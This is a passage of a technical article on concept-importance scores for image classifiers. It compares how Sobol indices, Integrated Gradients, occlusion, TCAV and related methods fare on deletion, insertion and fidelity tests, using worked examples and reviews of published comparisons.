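For the first two tests, the theorem also covers any other score that preserves the order of the contributions. The printed condition is slightly too weak because it requires only that a concept with a larger contribution gets at least as high a score. VarGrad, which gives every concept 0, would then count as optimal. The condition should require a strictly higher score for the larger contribution. The main text also mistakenly describes C-Insertion as adding concepts in increasing order of importance. The theorem is true only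 if the most important concepts are added first, as they are in the proof.

The residual a − uVᵀ affects neither the best order nor the correlation, because at a linear head it adds the same amount to every output, as a bias would. The theorems concern one image, but the short proof also works for a whole class. If the analyst removes concepts from every image in the same order, the best order follows the mean contributions, which are the weights times the mean coefficients.

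### How much the missing sign costs Sobol

The appendix of the paper derives closed forms for seven scores, but none for Sobol or HSIC. Total Sobol indices ignore the sign of a contribution, and the effect on the tests depends on the mix of signs:

- If every contribution is positive, the Sobol order is the same as the occlusion order and is optimal for C-Deletion and C-Insertion. C-µFidelity is still below 1 in general, because squaring exaggerates the large contributions. If the table added 2.5 instead of subtracting it, the correlation would be 0.97.
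- If every contribution is negative, the Sobol order is exactly reversed, which is the worst possible result.
- If the signs are mixed, each pair of concepts in the wrong order raises the sum of the C-Deletion outputs by the difference between their contributions. In the lemon example, Sobol removes the table too early relative to the leaves, which costs 3.5, and relative to the wedge, which costs 2.5. The total of 6 is the gap between the two sums, −5 and 1.

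Mixed signs are likely when the analyst explains the difference between two logits, because any concept that adds more to the second logit than the first counts as negative.

The signed index from Fel and colleagues' *Look at the Variance!* gives (0.55, −0.38, 0.06, 0). This restores the best order for C-Deletion and C-Insertion and raises C-µFidelity from 0.21 to 0.98. Taking the square root of the index before adding the sign raises C-µFidelity to exactly 1, because each score is then the contribution divided by a constant. At a linear head, though, computing the contributions directly is simpler.

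The evidence on whether signed scores work better than unsigned ones is mixed for nonlinear models. The signed version did worse on ImageNet photographs, but in the film-review test of Fel and colleagues it improved the deletion score from 0.662 to 0.598 on BERT and from 0.523 to 0.461 on an LSTM, an older type of language network. It probably helped there because a review often contains words that support the opposite verdict.

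### Two nonlinear heads

Suppose now that either of two concepts is enough for the "lemon" logit, which equals the larger of the two coefficients:

y = max(u₁, u₂)

Yellow colour has a coefficient of 1 and dimpled surface 0.9. A head with a single ReLU can compute this function exactly, as u₂ + ReLU(u₁ − u₂). The three scores that agreed on the linear head no longer do:

- Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). As the coefficients grow from zero together, yellow colour is always ahead, so only its derivative is ever above zero. Gradient times input gives the same result.
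- Occlusion gives (0.1, 0). Without yellow colour the logit falls only to 0.9, and without the dimpled surface it stays at 1.
- The total Sobol indices are (0.72, 0.47). The random masks often weaken yellow colour enough for the dimpled surface to determine the output.

All three methods rank yellow colour first. But Integrated Gradients suggests that only the colour matters, occlusion suggests that neither concept matters much, and Sobol suggests that both do.

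Integrated Gradients is also very sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. If the dimpled surface had a coefficient of 1.1 instead of 0.9, it would get all the credit and yellow colour would get none. The Sobol indices and SmoothGrad scores both change smoothly. The Sobol indices are 0.6 each when the coefficients are equal. With the coefficient at 0.9 and σ = 0.1, the value Fel and colleagues used in their experiments, SmoothGrad gives (0.76, 0.24), because the noise puts the dimpled surface ahead about a quarter of the time.

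The second example is the product u₁u₂ from the section on gradient scores, with stripes and horse-shaped body as the two concepts and both coefficients at 1. Occlusion and gradient times input both give (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), and the total Sobol indices are (0.57, 0.57). Each method scores the two concepts equally, so the methods differ only in how they count an effect that needs both.

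*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) treats such disagreements as different ways of dividing the same effects among the inputs. It splits the output into the independent effect of each input and the interaction effects of groups of inputs, and shows that each of the fourteen methods computes its scores as a weighted sum of these effects. In the paper's example, the output for "study room" is 3 if a book is present, plus 2 more if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present, so the output with all three is 5. Occlusion credits the whole interaction to each object, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, a total of 9. Shapley values split the interaction equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the others get ⅔ each.

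The product head has no independent effects and an interaction of 1. Occlusion gives each concept the full 1, and Integrated Gradients gives each half. On the maximum head, yellow alone gives a logit of 1 and the dimpled surface alone gives 0.9. Together they give 1 instead of 1.9, so the interaction is −0.9. Occlusion subtracts 0.9 from both concepts, which leaves 0.1 for yellow and 0 for the dimpled surface. Integrated Gradients subtracts it only from the dimpled surface, which leaves 1 and 0. Shapley values subtract half of it from each, which leaves 0.55 and 0.45.

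Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful score. An independent effect should go entirely to its own input, an interaction should go only to the inputs involved in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy all three, while occlusion fails the third. But the principles leave a lot undetermined, including whether the dimpled surface should get 0 or 0.45 with the maximum head. Deng and colleagues' analysis assumes a smooth function, so for ReLU networks it applies to a smoothed version.

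### When the rankings differ

Adding one more concept to the maximum head is enough to change the order. Suppose leaves have a coefficient of 1 and add half a unit to the logit:

y = max(u₁, u₂) + 0.5u₃

The logit is now 1.5. Leaves rank first by occlusion, second by Integrated Gradients and last by total Sobol index:

| | Yellow colour | Dimpled surface | Leaves | C-Deletion, average output | C-Insertion, average output |
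|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Total Sobol | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

None of the six possible concept orders is best on both tests. Occlusion and Sobol order the concepts differently but tie for the best possible C-Deletion result, while Integrated Gradients has the best possible C-Insertion result.

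The matroid argument fails on this head. The best single concept to remove is leaves, which lowers the logit to 1. The best pair is yellow colour and dimpled surface, which lowers it to 0.5. Since the best pair doesn't include the best single concept, no removal order can be optimal at every step.

C-µFidelity now depends on the size of the groups. When the test removes one concept at a time, occlusion has a correlation of 1 by definition, and Sobol has −0.51. When it removes two at a time, occlusion falls to −0.93 and Sobol rises to 0.79. Integrated Gradients has 0.19 in both cases. These correlations are extreme because three concepts make only three groups of either size. Still, the example shows that a test can favour the score that removes concepts in the way most similar to the test.

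### All the scores side by side

The table gives the scores for all four heads, rounded to two decimal places. The TCAV column is 1 if the derivative is positive for this one image and 0 otherwise. RISE and Sobol use uniform masks.

| Head and concept | Gradient | TCAV vote | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | RISE | Total Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: peel texture | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.55 |
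| Linear: wooden table | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Linear: leaves | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Linear: cut wedge | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Maximum: yellow colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Maximum: dimpled surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Product: stripes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Product: horse-shaped body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
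| Maximum plus leaves: yellow colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Maximum plus leaves: dimpled surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| Maximum plus leaves: leaves | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.29 |

Each column answers a different question about a concept:

- Gradient: how fast would the logit rise if the image had slightly more of it?
- TCAV vote: would slightly more of it raise the logit at all?
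- Gradient × input: how far would the logit fall without it, if the derivative stayed the same all the way to zero?
- Integrated Gradients: how much of the logit's total change comes through it when all the concepts grow from zero together?
- Occlusion: how far does the logit fall if only this concept is missing?
- RISE: how high is the logit on average when this concept is at full strength and random masks weaken the others?
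- Total Sobol: how much of the logit's variance under random masking involves it, alone or together with others?

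## Testing a ranking against the model

At the penultimate layer, theorems show which scores do best on the standard tests. At any other layer, the analyst has to change the concepts and check whether the output changes as the ranking predicts. These tests take little compute because every run starts from the chosen layer, but their results depend on how the analyst removes a concept and what the ranking is compared with.

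### Checking the reconstruction first

The scores explain g(uVᵀ), so the first step is to compare this output with the network's real output, g(a). The relative reconstruction error, which Fel and colleagues put at 0.57 for NMF on ResNet50, doesn't measure how close the two outputs are. If this error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activation, an activation of length 10 with an error of 0.57 has a residual of length 5.7.

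With a linear head, leaving out the residual changes the logit by the dot product of the residual and the class's weights. If the weights have length 1, the change can be as large as 5.7 in either direction, or zero if the residual is perpendicular to the weights. A residual pointing in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions would typically change the logit by about 0.13. Real residuals aren't random, and the factorisation doesn't use the weights, so the output could be nearly perfect or very poor with an error of 0.57.

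The analyst should therefore measure the output directly. Zhang and colleagues measured the average error in the class's logit, as a fraction of the logit, and the share of images that keep the same top label. If the explanation concerns the difference between two logits, the analyst should check that difference too, because a dictionary extracted from photographs of lemons may reproduce the "lemon" logit well but the "orange" logit badly. As a rule of thumb, if the output error is larger than the gap between two concepts' scores, the concepts may rank differently in the real network.

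Passing this check is not evidence that the scores are correct. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) show this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They started with an explanation that is perfect by construction, using the weights of a ResNet-50's final linear layer as the concept directions and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions as well.

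They compared their own test, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), with Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction check. SURF multiplies each concept's coefficient by its importance, adds up the products to predict each logit, and compares the predictions with the model's real outputs for all classes. In the table, an error of 0 means the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly, and 1 is the worst possible error.

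| Explanation | Same top label, reconstruction | Same top label, SURF | Probability error, reconstruction | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True directions and importances | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| True directions, random importances | 100% | 97.5% | 0 | 0.86 |
| Random directions and importances | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The reconstruction check gave a perfect result even with random importances because it never uses them. The top label was also too coarse a measure for SURF, since it stayed the same in 97.5 per cent of cases even though the probabilities were badly wrong.

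SURF does use the importances, but it suits only scores that behave like weights. For the lemon photograph in the previous section, multiplying the plain gradients by the coefficients gives 1.5, the correct logit. Doing the same with the occlusion scores gives 7.5, because those scores already include the coefficients. If an analyst entered occlusion scores or Sobol indices directly, the result would depend on their units as much as their accuracy. SURF also works only at the final linear layer.

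### The three tests

Let D(n) be the output with the n highest-scoring concepts set to zero, and I(n) the output with only those n concepts present. With k concepts, the first two tests are

C-Deletion = [D(0) + D(1) + … + D(k)] ÷ (k + 1)

C-Insertion = [I(0) + I(1) + … + I(k)] ÷ (k + 1)

Lower is better for C-Deletion and higher is better for C-Insertion. Software often computes the area under the curve instead, which gives the two endpoints half weight. This doesn't affect the comparison between scores, because every ranking of the same concepts has the same endpoints.

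C-Insertion must add the highest-scoring concept first. The appendix of Fel and colleagues' paper and Fel's thesis both give this order, but the paper's main text gives increasing order. Adding concepts in increasing order produces the same outputs as C-Deletion in reverse, so an analyst who chose the ranking with the highest average output would choose the worst one.

C-µFidelity, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, is a correlation across random groups S of m concepts:

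C-µFidelity = corr(Σᵢ∈S φᵢ(u), g(uVᵀ) − g(u₍S₎Vᵀ))

Here u₍S₎ is u with every concept in S set to zero. A dictionary of 25 concepts has 53,130 groups of five, so the analyst draws a random sample of a few hundred. The analyst should report the value of m with the result, since the best score for single removals can be among the worst for larger groups.

In a good C-Deletion curve, the output falls steeply at first and then stays nearly flat. If the output rises at a step, the concept removed there was counting against the class. If the output falls late, either the score ranked an important concept too low or several redundant concepts had to be removed before the output could change. The analyst can tell which by removing only the concept removed at that step.

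The average can hide such differences. Suppose removing four concepts in the order given by one ranking produces outputs of 10, 2, 2, 2 and 0, starting with none removed, while another ranking produces 10, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Both average 3.2, but the first ranking is better for a reader who will see only the top concept, and the second is better for a reader who will see the top two. It therefore helps to plot the curves and, if the explanation will show k concepts, to report the output after k removals.

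The test must also match the kind of score. A local score gives each image its own order of removal, while a global score gives one order for the whole class, which the analyst should apply to every image. Fel and colleagues tested global rankings on more than 100,000 images in *CRAFT*. Images with large logits will dominate the average unless the analyst first divides each curve by its starting output.

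### Which scores the tests favour

Even with a linear head, the best deletion order depends on the test's baseline, as the lemon example showed. A test that deletes concepts by setting them to zero therefore favours scores that use a zero baseline, and a different baseline can favour a different score.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) make this point for pixels. They prove that, for a linear model and deletion to zero, the best scores are the same four as for concepts. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, but the sign is wrong. This noise raises a pixel by half a unit on average, which raises the output if the weight is positive. Deleting the pixels with the highest gradients first then gives the highest average output, which is the worst result. The claim is correct for noise that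 lowers the pixels. With either kind of noise, the best order depends only on the gradients, so their broader conclusion that the best score can depend on the baseline still holds.

They found the same problem in a ResNet50, using 14,000 explanations and 11 baselines, including noise, fixed values, shuffled pixels and filtered images. The deletion ranking of the methods varied greatly with the baseline. The insertion results were much steadier, but this was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from any the network had been trained on. The insertion test therefore mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. In contrast, about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

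Something similar probably happens with concepts below the penultimate layer. C-Insertion starts from an all-zero activation and adds a single concept, which gives an activation that few real images would produce. C-Deletion starts from the full reconstruction, so its first few steps are likely the most trustworthy part of either curve.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Bluecher and colleagues proposed, doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline. When Picard and colleagues tested this difference on 12 methods with 10 baselines, the rankings still changed with the baseline. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes the same difference with two ways of altering the image because the result is sensitive to that choice. Two baselines, such as zero and the dataset mean, are a sensible minimum for concepts as well. If a score ranks first with only one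 of them, the analyst should name that baseline when reporting the result.

A more realistic replacement isn't necessarily better. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in whatever the test removes, it will replace the snow with more snow, and the output will barely change. They instead search for an image that makes all the activations in the penultimate layer zero. A concept test at that layer gets the same zero activations by setting every coefficient to zero, which is a good argument for using zero as the baseline there.

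C-Deletion penalises Sobol indices and other unsigned scores because they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. To test only how well these scores estimate the size of each effect, the analyst can run C-Deletion separately on the concepts that raise the output and those that lower it. A lower average is better for the first group, and a higher average is better for the second. For the lemon photograph, Sobol and occlusion rank the concepts within each group in the same order, so Sobol's deficit on the ordinary test came entirely from the missing sign. For signed scores, the analyst can check the signs separately by measuring the share of concepts whose removal changes the output in the predicted direction.

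Occlusion has an advantage in deletion and insertion tests because it measures almost the same thing they do. The appendix of *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of language models, argues that a score based on zeroing features should in theory be the upper bound for both tests. This is true for single removals, or when effects add up, but not in general. In the earlier example with yellow colour, dimpled surface and leaves, Integrated Gradients had a better C-Insertion result than occlusion. The language-model study instead records how often the predicted label changes as it removes 5 per cent of the words at a time. This weakens occlusion's advantage but ignores changes too small to affect the label.

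Some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. Integrated Gradients, for example, would pass even where it divided the credit misleadingly. The check is therefore useful for finding coding errors but not for choosing between scores.

### Are deletion tests valid at all?

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests because setting a concept's coefficient to zero may not completely remove that concept, may alter other concepts, and may create an activation that real images never produce.

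NMF directions can overlap at every layer, so setting "yellow colour" to zero may leave some yellow in the direction for "dimpled surface". The test then measures the effect of removing a dictionary entry, which may be less than the effect of removing everything a person would call yellow. This is acceptable for comparing scores on a fixed dictionary, since they all score the same entries, but the analyst shouldn't describe the result as the effect of yellow in general.

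The second objection is weakest at the final layer, the only one that Kumar and Ahuja tested. A linear head computes the same weighted sum for every activation, so an unusual activation cannot make its output erratic. The objection does apply at earlier layers, but SURF doesn't work there either. Deletion tests are still useful at those layers if the analyst gives little weight to steps where the altered activation is far from any real one.

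### Comparing with random and deliberately bad rankings

A C-Deletion result means little on its own, because removing concepts in any order usually lowers the output. The natural comparison is with random orders. The lemon photograph has four concepts, which can be removed in 24 orders. The Sobol order scores better than 14 of the others, the same as one and worse than eight. This is a much weaker result than its advantage over the random average suggests.

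*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) examined tests that delete pixels, blur them or replace them with the average colour. Across several convolutional networks and vision transformers, these tests often failed to clearly separate real attribution methods from randomly generated maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. If a test can't separate real scores from random or absurd ones, there is little reason to trust its ranking of the real scores.

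The random baseline has to be fair. If most concepts in the dictionary are absent from any one image, most of the concepts that a random order ranks early will have a coefficient of zero, and almost any score will beat it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this by drawing its random concepts only from those that contribute positively to the prediction. It then compares accuracy after removing the top n concepts with accuracy after removing n random ones, and repeats the comparison keeping only those concepts.

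One random draw isn't enough, because it will often include an important concept by chance. If 5 of 25 concepts matter, a random group of five contains at least one of them 71 per cent of the time. It is feasible to test a hundred random orders per image, and the analyst can report how many of them the score beats.

To estimate how good a ranking could be, the analyst can also build an order one step at a time, always removing the concept that lowers the output the most. With 25 concepts, this takes 325 head evaluations per image. This order isn't always the best possible, but it is a useful benchmark. If random orders average 6, a score's order gets 3 and the step-by-step order gets 2.8, there is little left to gain.

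Insertion and deletion curves can also be used to produce a ranking. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does this by directly optimising the areas under the curves. The resulting ranking should do well on those curves, so a good score is evidence that the optimisation worked, but not independent evidence that the ranking is faithful. To get independent evidence, the analyst needs a test that the optimisation didn't use, such as C-µFidelity or deletion with a different baseline.

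### Retraining after removal

When removing a concept changes the output, the cause may be the loss of the concept or the unusual activation the removal creates. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019 to separate the two. They remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer unusual to it.

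A concept version takes much less compute because only the head needs retraining. The analyst sets the chosen concepts to zero in all the training activations, trains a new head on them, and tests it on new images with the same concepts set to zero. All the classes must share one dictionary, and the analyst should repeat the procedure with random concepts for comparison.

However, an importance score is meant to describe the original head, and retraining produces a new one. Suppose removing yellow colour lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, and retraining restores it to 88. The original head may have reacted badly to the unusual activations, or it may have relied on yellow while the new head learned to use the dimpled surface instead. ROAR can't distinguish these explanations, since it measures how much information the other concepts lack.

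Removing different concepts from different classes can reveal the class to the new head. If the analyst always removes stripes from zebras and peel texture from lemons, the head can learn that an image without stripes is a zebra. The safest approach is to remove the same concepts from every image.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that ROAR, insertion, deletion and ROAD, a related test without retraining, rank the same methods differently. If ROAR and C-Deletion disagree on concepts, that is therefore a reason to look for redundancy, but it doesn't prove that either test is wrong.

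### Randomising the head

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). According to Picard and colleagues' summary, Adebayo's team gradually replaced a network's weights with random ones, and separately trained a network on random labels. A heatmap that stayed the same after either change could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

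For concepts, the analyst keeps V and u fixed, randomises the weights of g, and recomputes the scores. If the ranking hardly changes, it mostly reflects the coefficients. Some similarity is normal, though. In the lemon photograph, the coefficients are 4 for leaves, 2 for peel texture and 1 for the table. If the weights of a linear head were drawn at random from a normal distribution, leaves would still have the highest Sobol index 67 per cent of the time. The analyst should therefore compare the original ranking with those from many random heads, rather than expect zero correlation.

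This check can expose a bad score, but passing it doesn't show that a score is good. With a linear head, the plain gradient depends only on the weights, so it passes easily. But it ranks the cut wedge as the most important concept even though the photograph doesn't contain one.

### Planting concepts with known effects

The most direct test uses a model for which the analyst already knows the correct ranking. A simple case is the perfect explanation that Kumar and Ahuja built from a linear layer. To include interactions between concepts, the analyst can keep the real dictionary and coefficients but replace the head with a formula that contains those interactions.

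Suppose the planted head is the earlier formula for the two peel concepts, 5 · min(u₁ + u₂, 2), with 2 units of each, in a dictionary of 25 concepts. The other 23 have no effect. The exact scores are:

| Score | Each of the two peel concepts | Each of the 23 ignored concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 0 |
| RISE | 10 | 8.33 |
| Total Sobol | 0.6 | 0 |

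The plain gradient and occlusion miss both concepts that matter. RISE ranks those two first, but a reader who looked only at its values might conclude that all 25 concepts were important.

A formula doesn't always determine a single correct score, because there are several reasonable ways to divide an interaction between concepts. But it shows which concepts have no effect, which have equal effects, and whether each one raises or lowers the output. These are the properties to test, using formulas that include saturation, redundancy and concepts of opposite sign.

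A planted head may be much simpler than a real one, so a more demanding test is to plant the concept in the training data. When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained several networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy fell if the network had relied on the text. The TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts closely matched these results.

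A network may not use a caption added to the data, so the accuracy check is essential. With an automatic dictionary, the analyst must also confirm that one of the concepts responds to the caption. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the factorisation missed the planted concept, not that the scoring method failed.

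## What published comparisons found

Three published experiments kept the concepts fixed and varied only the score. *CRAFT* (Fel and colleagues) compared Sobol indices with TCAV. In a later paper from 2023, Fel and colleagues compared eight scores at four depths of one network. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores with the contributions that the paper's network computes as part of its prediction. All three experiments used image classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested each score's ranking by removing or adding concepts in ranked order.

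| | *CRAFT* | Fel and colleagues, 2023 | Parchami-Araghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50V2 | ResNet50 | B-cos versions of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 |
| Concepts | 25 per class | One NMF dictionary per class | 8,192 or 16,384, shared by all classes |
| Scores | TCAV, total Sobol | Eight, including gradient, occlusion and random-mask scores | Plain gradient, total Sobol, built-in contributions |
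| Images | 100,000, with five random seeds | Ten classes | 400, from 50 classes |
| Tests | Deletion, insertion | C-Deletion, C-Insertion, C-µFidelity | Deletion |

All three papers publish their results as curves, without tables of values, so readers can see which score did better but not exactly by how much.

### Sobol indices against TCAV

*CRAFT* ranked each class's concepts separately by TCAV score and by total Sobol index. The Sobol order gave the steeper curve for the predicted class's logit in both the deletion and the insertion test. This held for the NMF concepts that CRAFT normally uses and for concepts from PCA, ICA (independent component analysis) and RCA, another factorisation. The five runs covered half a million images in total and varied little, so the average is precise, but only for one network and the classes the researchers selected.

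CRAFT uses Sobol indices because gradients are noisy, but this experiment doesn't test that reason. TCAV also ignores the size of the derivative, while a Sobol index depends on the size of the effect, so either difference could explain why Sobol indices did better. Including gradient times input, averaged over the class, would have helped to separate the two explanations, because that score uses gradients and keeps their size.

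Sobol indices can beat TCAV even when the gradients have no noise. Suppose five concepts at a linear head contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 15. Every derivative is positive, so TCAV gives each concept a score of 1 and cannot rank them. A random order gives an average C-Deletion output of 7.5, and the Sobol order gives 5.8, the lowest possible. The paper doesn't name the layer it used for this test. If it was the penultimate layer, ties like these may account for much of the result.

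Sobol indices beat TCAV even though unsigned scores are at a disadvantage in these tests. The missing sign may have mattered little here because the dictionary came from images that the network assigns to the class, and most concepts in such images probably support that class.

The experiment is good evidence for preferring Sobol indices to TCAV when ranking a class's concepts, but it provides no evidence for preferring them to any other score. It left out occlusion and gradient times input, which no score can beat on these tests when the head is linear.

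Fel and colleagues also reran CRAFT on a ResNet50V2 with random weights, and the top concepts for "chain saw" became little more than colour histograms. Because this check randomises both the encoder and the head, it shows that concept extraction depends on what the network has learned, but not that the importance score does.

### Eight scores on one network

The 2023 comparison is the broadest of the three. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts with NMF after each of four successive blocks of a ResNet50, applied eight scores to each dictionary, and ran all three faithfulness tests. Averaged over the eight scores, the results on every test improved with each block closer to the output.

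The settings matter when using these results to choose a score. Integrated Gradients averaged the derivative at 30 points, which takes about 30 forward and backward passes, while the Sobol indices would need 832 runs of the head for 25 concepts. The comparison therefore doesn't show which score does best for a given amount of computing. SmoothGrad and VarGrad used 30 noisy copies of the coefficients, with the same noise level at every layer. Noise of 0.1 is large if a layer's coefficients are typically 0.2 but negligible if they are typically 20, so a poor result at one layer could come from the noise level.

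The experiment also used only one network. Fel and colleagues measured NMF's reconstruction error at the last layer of three networks and found 0.57 for ResNet50, 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2. The scores might compare differently on a network where the concepts leave out more of the activations.

For the rest of the paper, the researchers used NMF at the penultimate layer with Integrated Gradients. Their theorems support Integrated Gradients at that layer, but no more than they support gradient times input, occlusion or RISE. Using Integrated Gradients there instead of gradient times input takes slightly more computing time but otherwise makes no difference. The theorems don't apply at earlier layers, so an analyst who uses the same combination there is relying on the experiment alone.

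### Contributions built into the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took a different approach. They built FaCT, a classifier whose logits are exact sums of concept contributions at any layer. It combines a sparse autoencoder with a B-cos network, a kind of network whose layers have no constant terms. Each B-cos layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and those weights depend on the input. For any one image, a stack of such layers therefore acts as a single matrix, and the logit is

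y = w̃₁(u)u₁ + w̃₂(u)u₂ + … + w̃ₖ(u)uₖ

The built-in contribution of concept i is w̃ᵢ(u)uᵢ, summed over all positions in the feature map, where the tilde marks a weight that changes with the image. The rest of the network receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so there is no residual that the scores could leave out. This lowers ImageNet accuracy by up to 3 percentage points compared with the B-cos network alone.

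The researchers then deleted concepts in order, ranked by built-in contribution, by plain gradient or by Sobol index. They used eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes and recorded both the top logit and the accuracy. Deleting concepts by built-in contribution gave the sharpest drop on both measures in both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50.

Both competing scores were at a disadvantage. Computing Sobol indices requires running the head for every concept in every row of masks, so the researchers cut the number of rows from the 32 in CRAFT to 4. Even then, each image needed more than 32,000 runs with 8,192 concepts and, by the usual formula, about 65,500 with 16,384. With 32 rows, the larger dictionary would need more than 524,000. The researchers conclude that some scores designed for a few concepts per class may be hard to scale to large shared dictionaries.

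Four rows give a very noisy ranking. By the rough formula for concepts that don't interact, the standard error of each index is about 59 per cent of its value. The computation was partly avoidable, because a concept with a coefficient of zero always has a Sobol index of zero. At the last block, the autoencoder keeps at most 16 concepts at each position, and the feature map for a standard ImageNet image has 7 × 7 positions, so at most 784 concepts can be active in one image. Masking only those, with the full 32 rows, would take at most 25,120 runs, fewer than four rows required for the whole dictionary. The saving would be smaller at earlier blocks, which have more positions and keep 32 concepts at each.

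The plain gradient has a different disadvantage, which is that it can be large for a concept that the image doesn't contain. At the last block, at least 95 per cent of the dictionary is inactive in any image. Deleting an inactive concept changes nothing, so many of the first deletions in a ranking by plain gradient can have no effect. Gradient times input gives all inactive concepts a score of zero, and would have been a much stronger method to compare against.

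Contributions that add up exactly to the logit can also give a wrong estimate of how the logit changes when a concept is removed. For example, a B-cos unit with two input coefficients multiplies their weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the weights and the coefficients. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the coefficients are 3 and 2, the weighted sum is 3.4, the cosine is 0.943 and the output is 3.21.

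| Score | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in contribution | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Gradient × input | 1.18 | 2.03 |
| Occlusion | 1.93 | 2.13 |

The built-in contributions rank the first concept higher, although removing the second lowers the output more. This happens because removing a concept also changes the angle, and therefore the weight of the remaining concept. Gradient times input also adds up to 3.21, so an exact sum is no reason to prefer either method. The built-in contributions may still do better in a full network, but the experiment would need to include occlusion and gradient times input to show this.

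At the earliest of the three blocks, deleting a few concepts that were active in every image made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs because it has no constant term. Setting such a concept to zero shifts every activation outside the range the network normally produces. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, and the built-in contributions still did best. Replacing coefficients with their means instead of zero would have largely avoided the problem.

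### Scores at earlier layers

The 2023 comparison and FaCT both suggest that scores become less reliable further from the output. In the 2023 comparison, the concepts change with the layer, so the trend has several possible causes. FaCT gives more direct evidence because all the rankings at one layer use the same dictionary and the same head. FaCT's built-in contributions had a larger lead at earlier layers in both networks. Sobol indices used four rows of masks at every layer, so the small number doesn't by itself explain why the lead grew.

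Still, the comparison covers only two scores, both with known weaknesses, and compares them only with the built-in contributions. A better test would add random orders at every layer and plot each score's advantage over them. If gradient noise were the cause, the gradient scores would lose their advantage faster than occlusion at layers farther from the output.

This matters most when an analyst has to use a layer before the last. When a concept is hard to understand at the last layer, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of image crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. The resulting sub-concepts may be easier to name, but any importance scores for them are computed at a depth where such scores have performed worse.

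### How later papers use these results

*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) ranks concepts by Sobol index and cites CRAFT for this choice because of its "demonstrated effectiveness in extracting interpretable and spatially coherent concepts". That reason concerns the concepts, which come from NMF and would be the same with any other score. CRAFT's only evidence about the score is that Sobol indices ranked concepts better than TCAV in one ResNet50V2. This does not show that Sobol indices are the most accurate score available, or that they suit the networks and datasets in *FACE*, which include a ResNet-34 and photographs from COCO and CelebA.

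FACE's choice of importance score may do little harm, since the method is mainly about extraction. It adds a penalty to NMF when the network's predictions from the reconstruction differ from those from the real activations. CRAFT has no such penalty. On a set of images that the network had classified perfectly, only 40 per cent of those labelled "train" kept their label when the network worked from CRAFT's reconstruction. For the other 60 per cent, even an accurate importance score for "train" explains an activation that the network would label as something else.

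Bhusal and colleagues also show that the top-ranked concept can change with the dictionary even when the score stays the same. For photographs of rabbits, the concept with the highest Sobol index was the head in CRAFT's dictionary and the fur of the body in FACE's. A reader comparing two published explanations could easily wrongly attribute such a difference to the scoring method.

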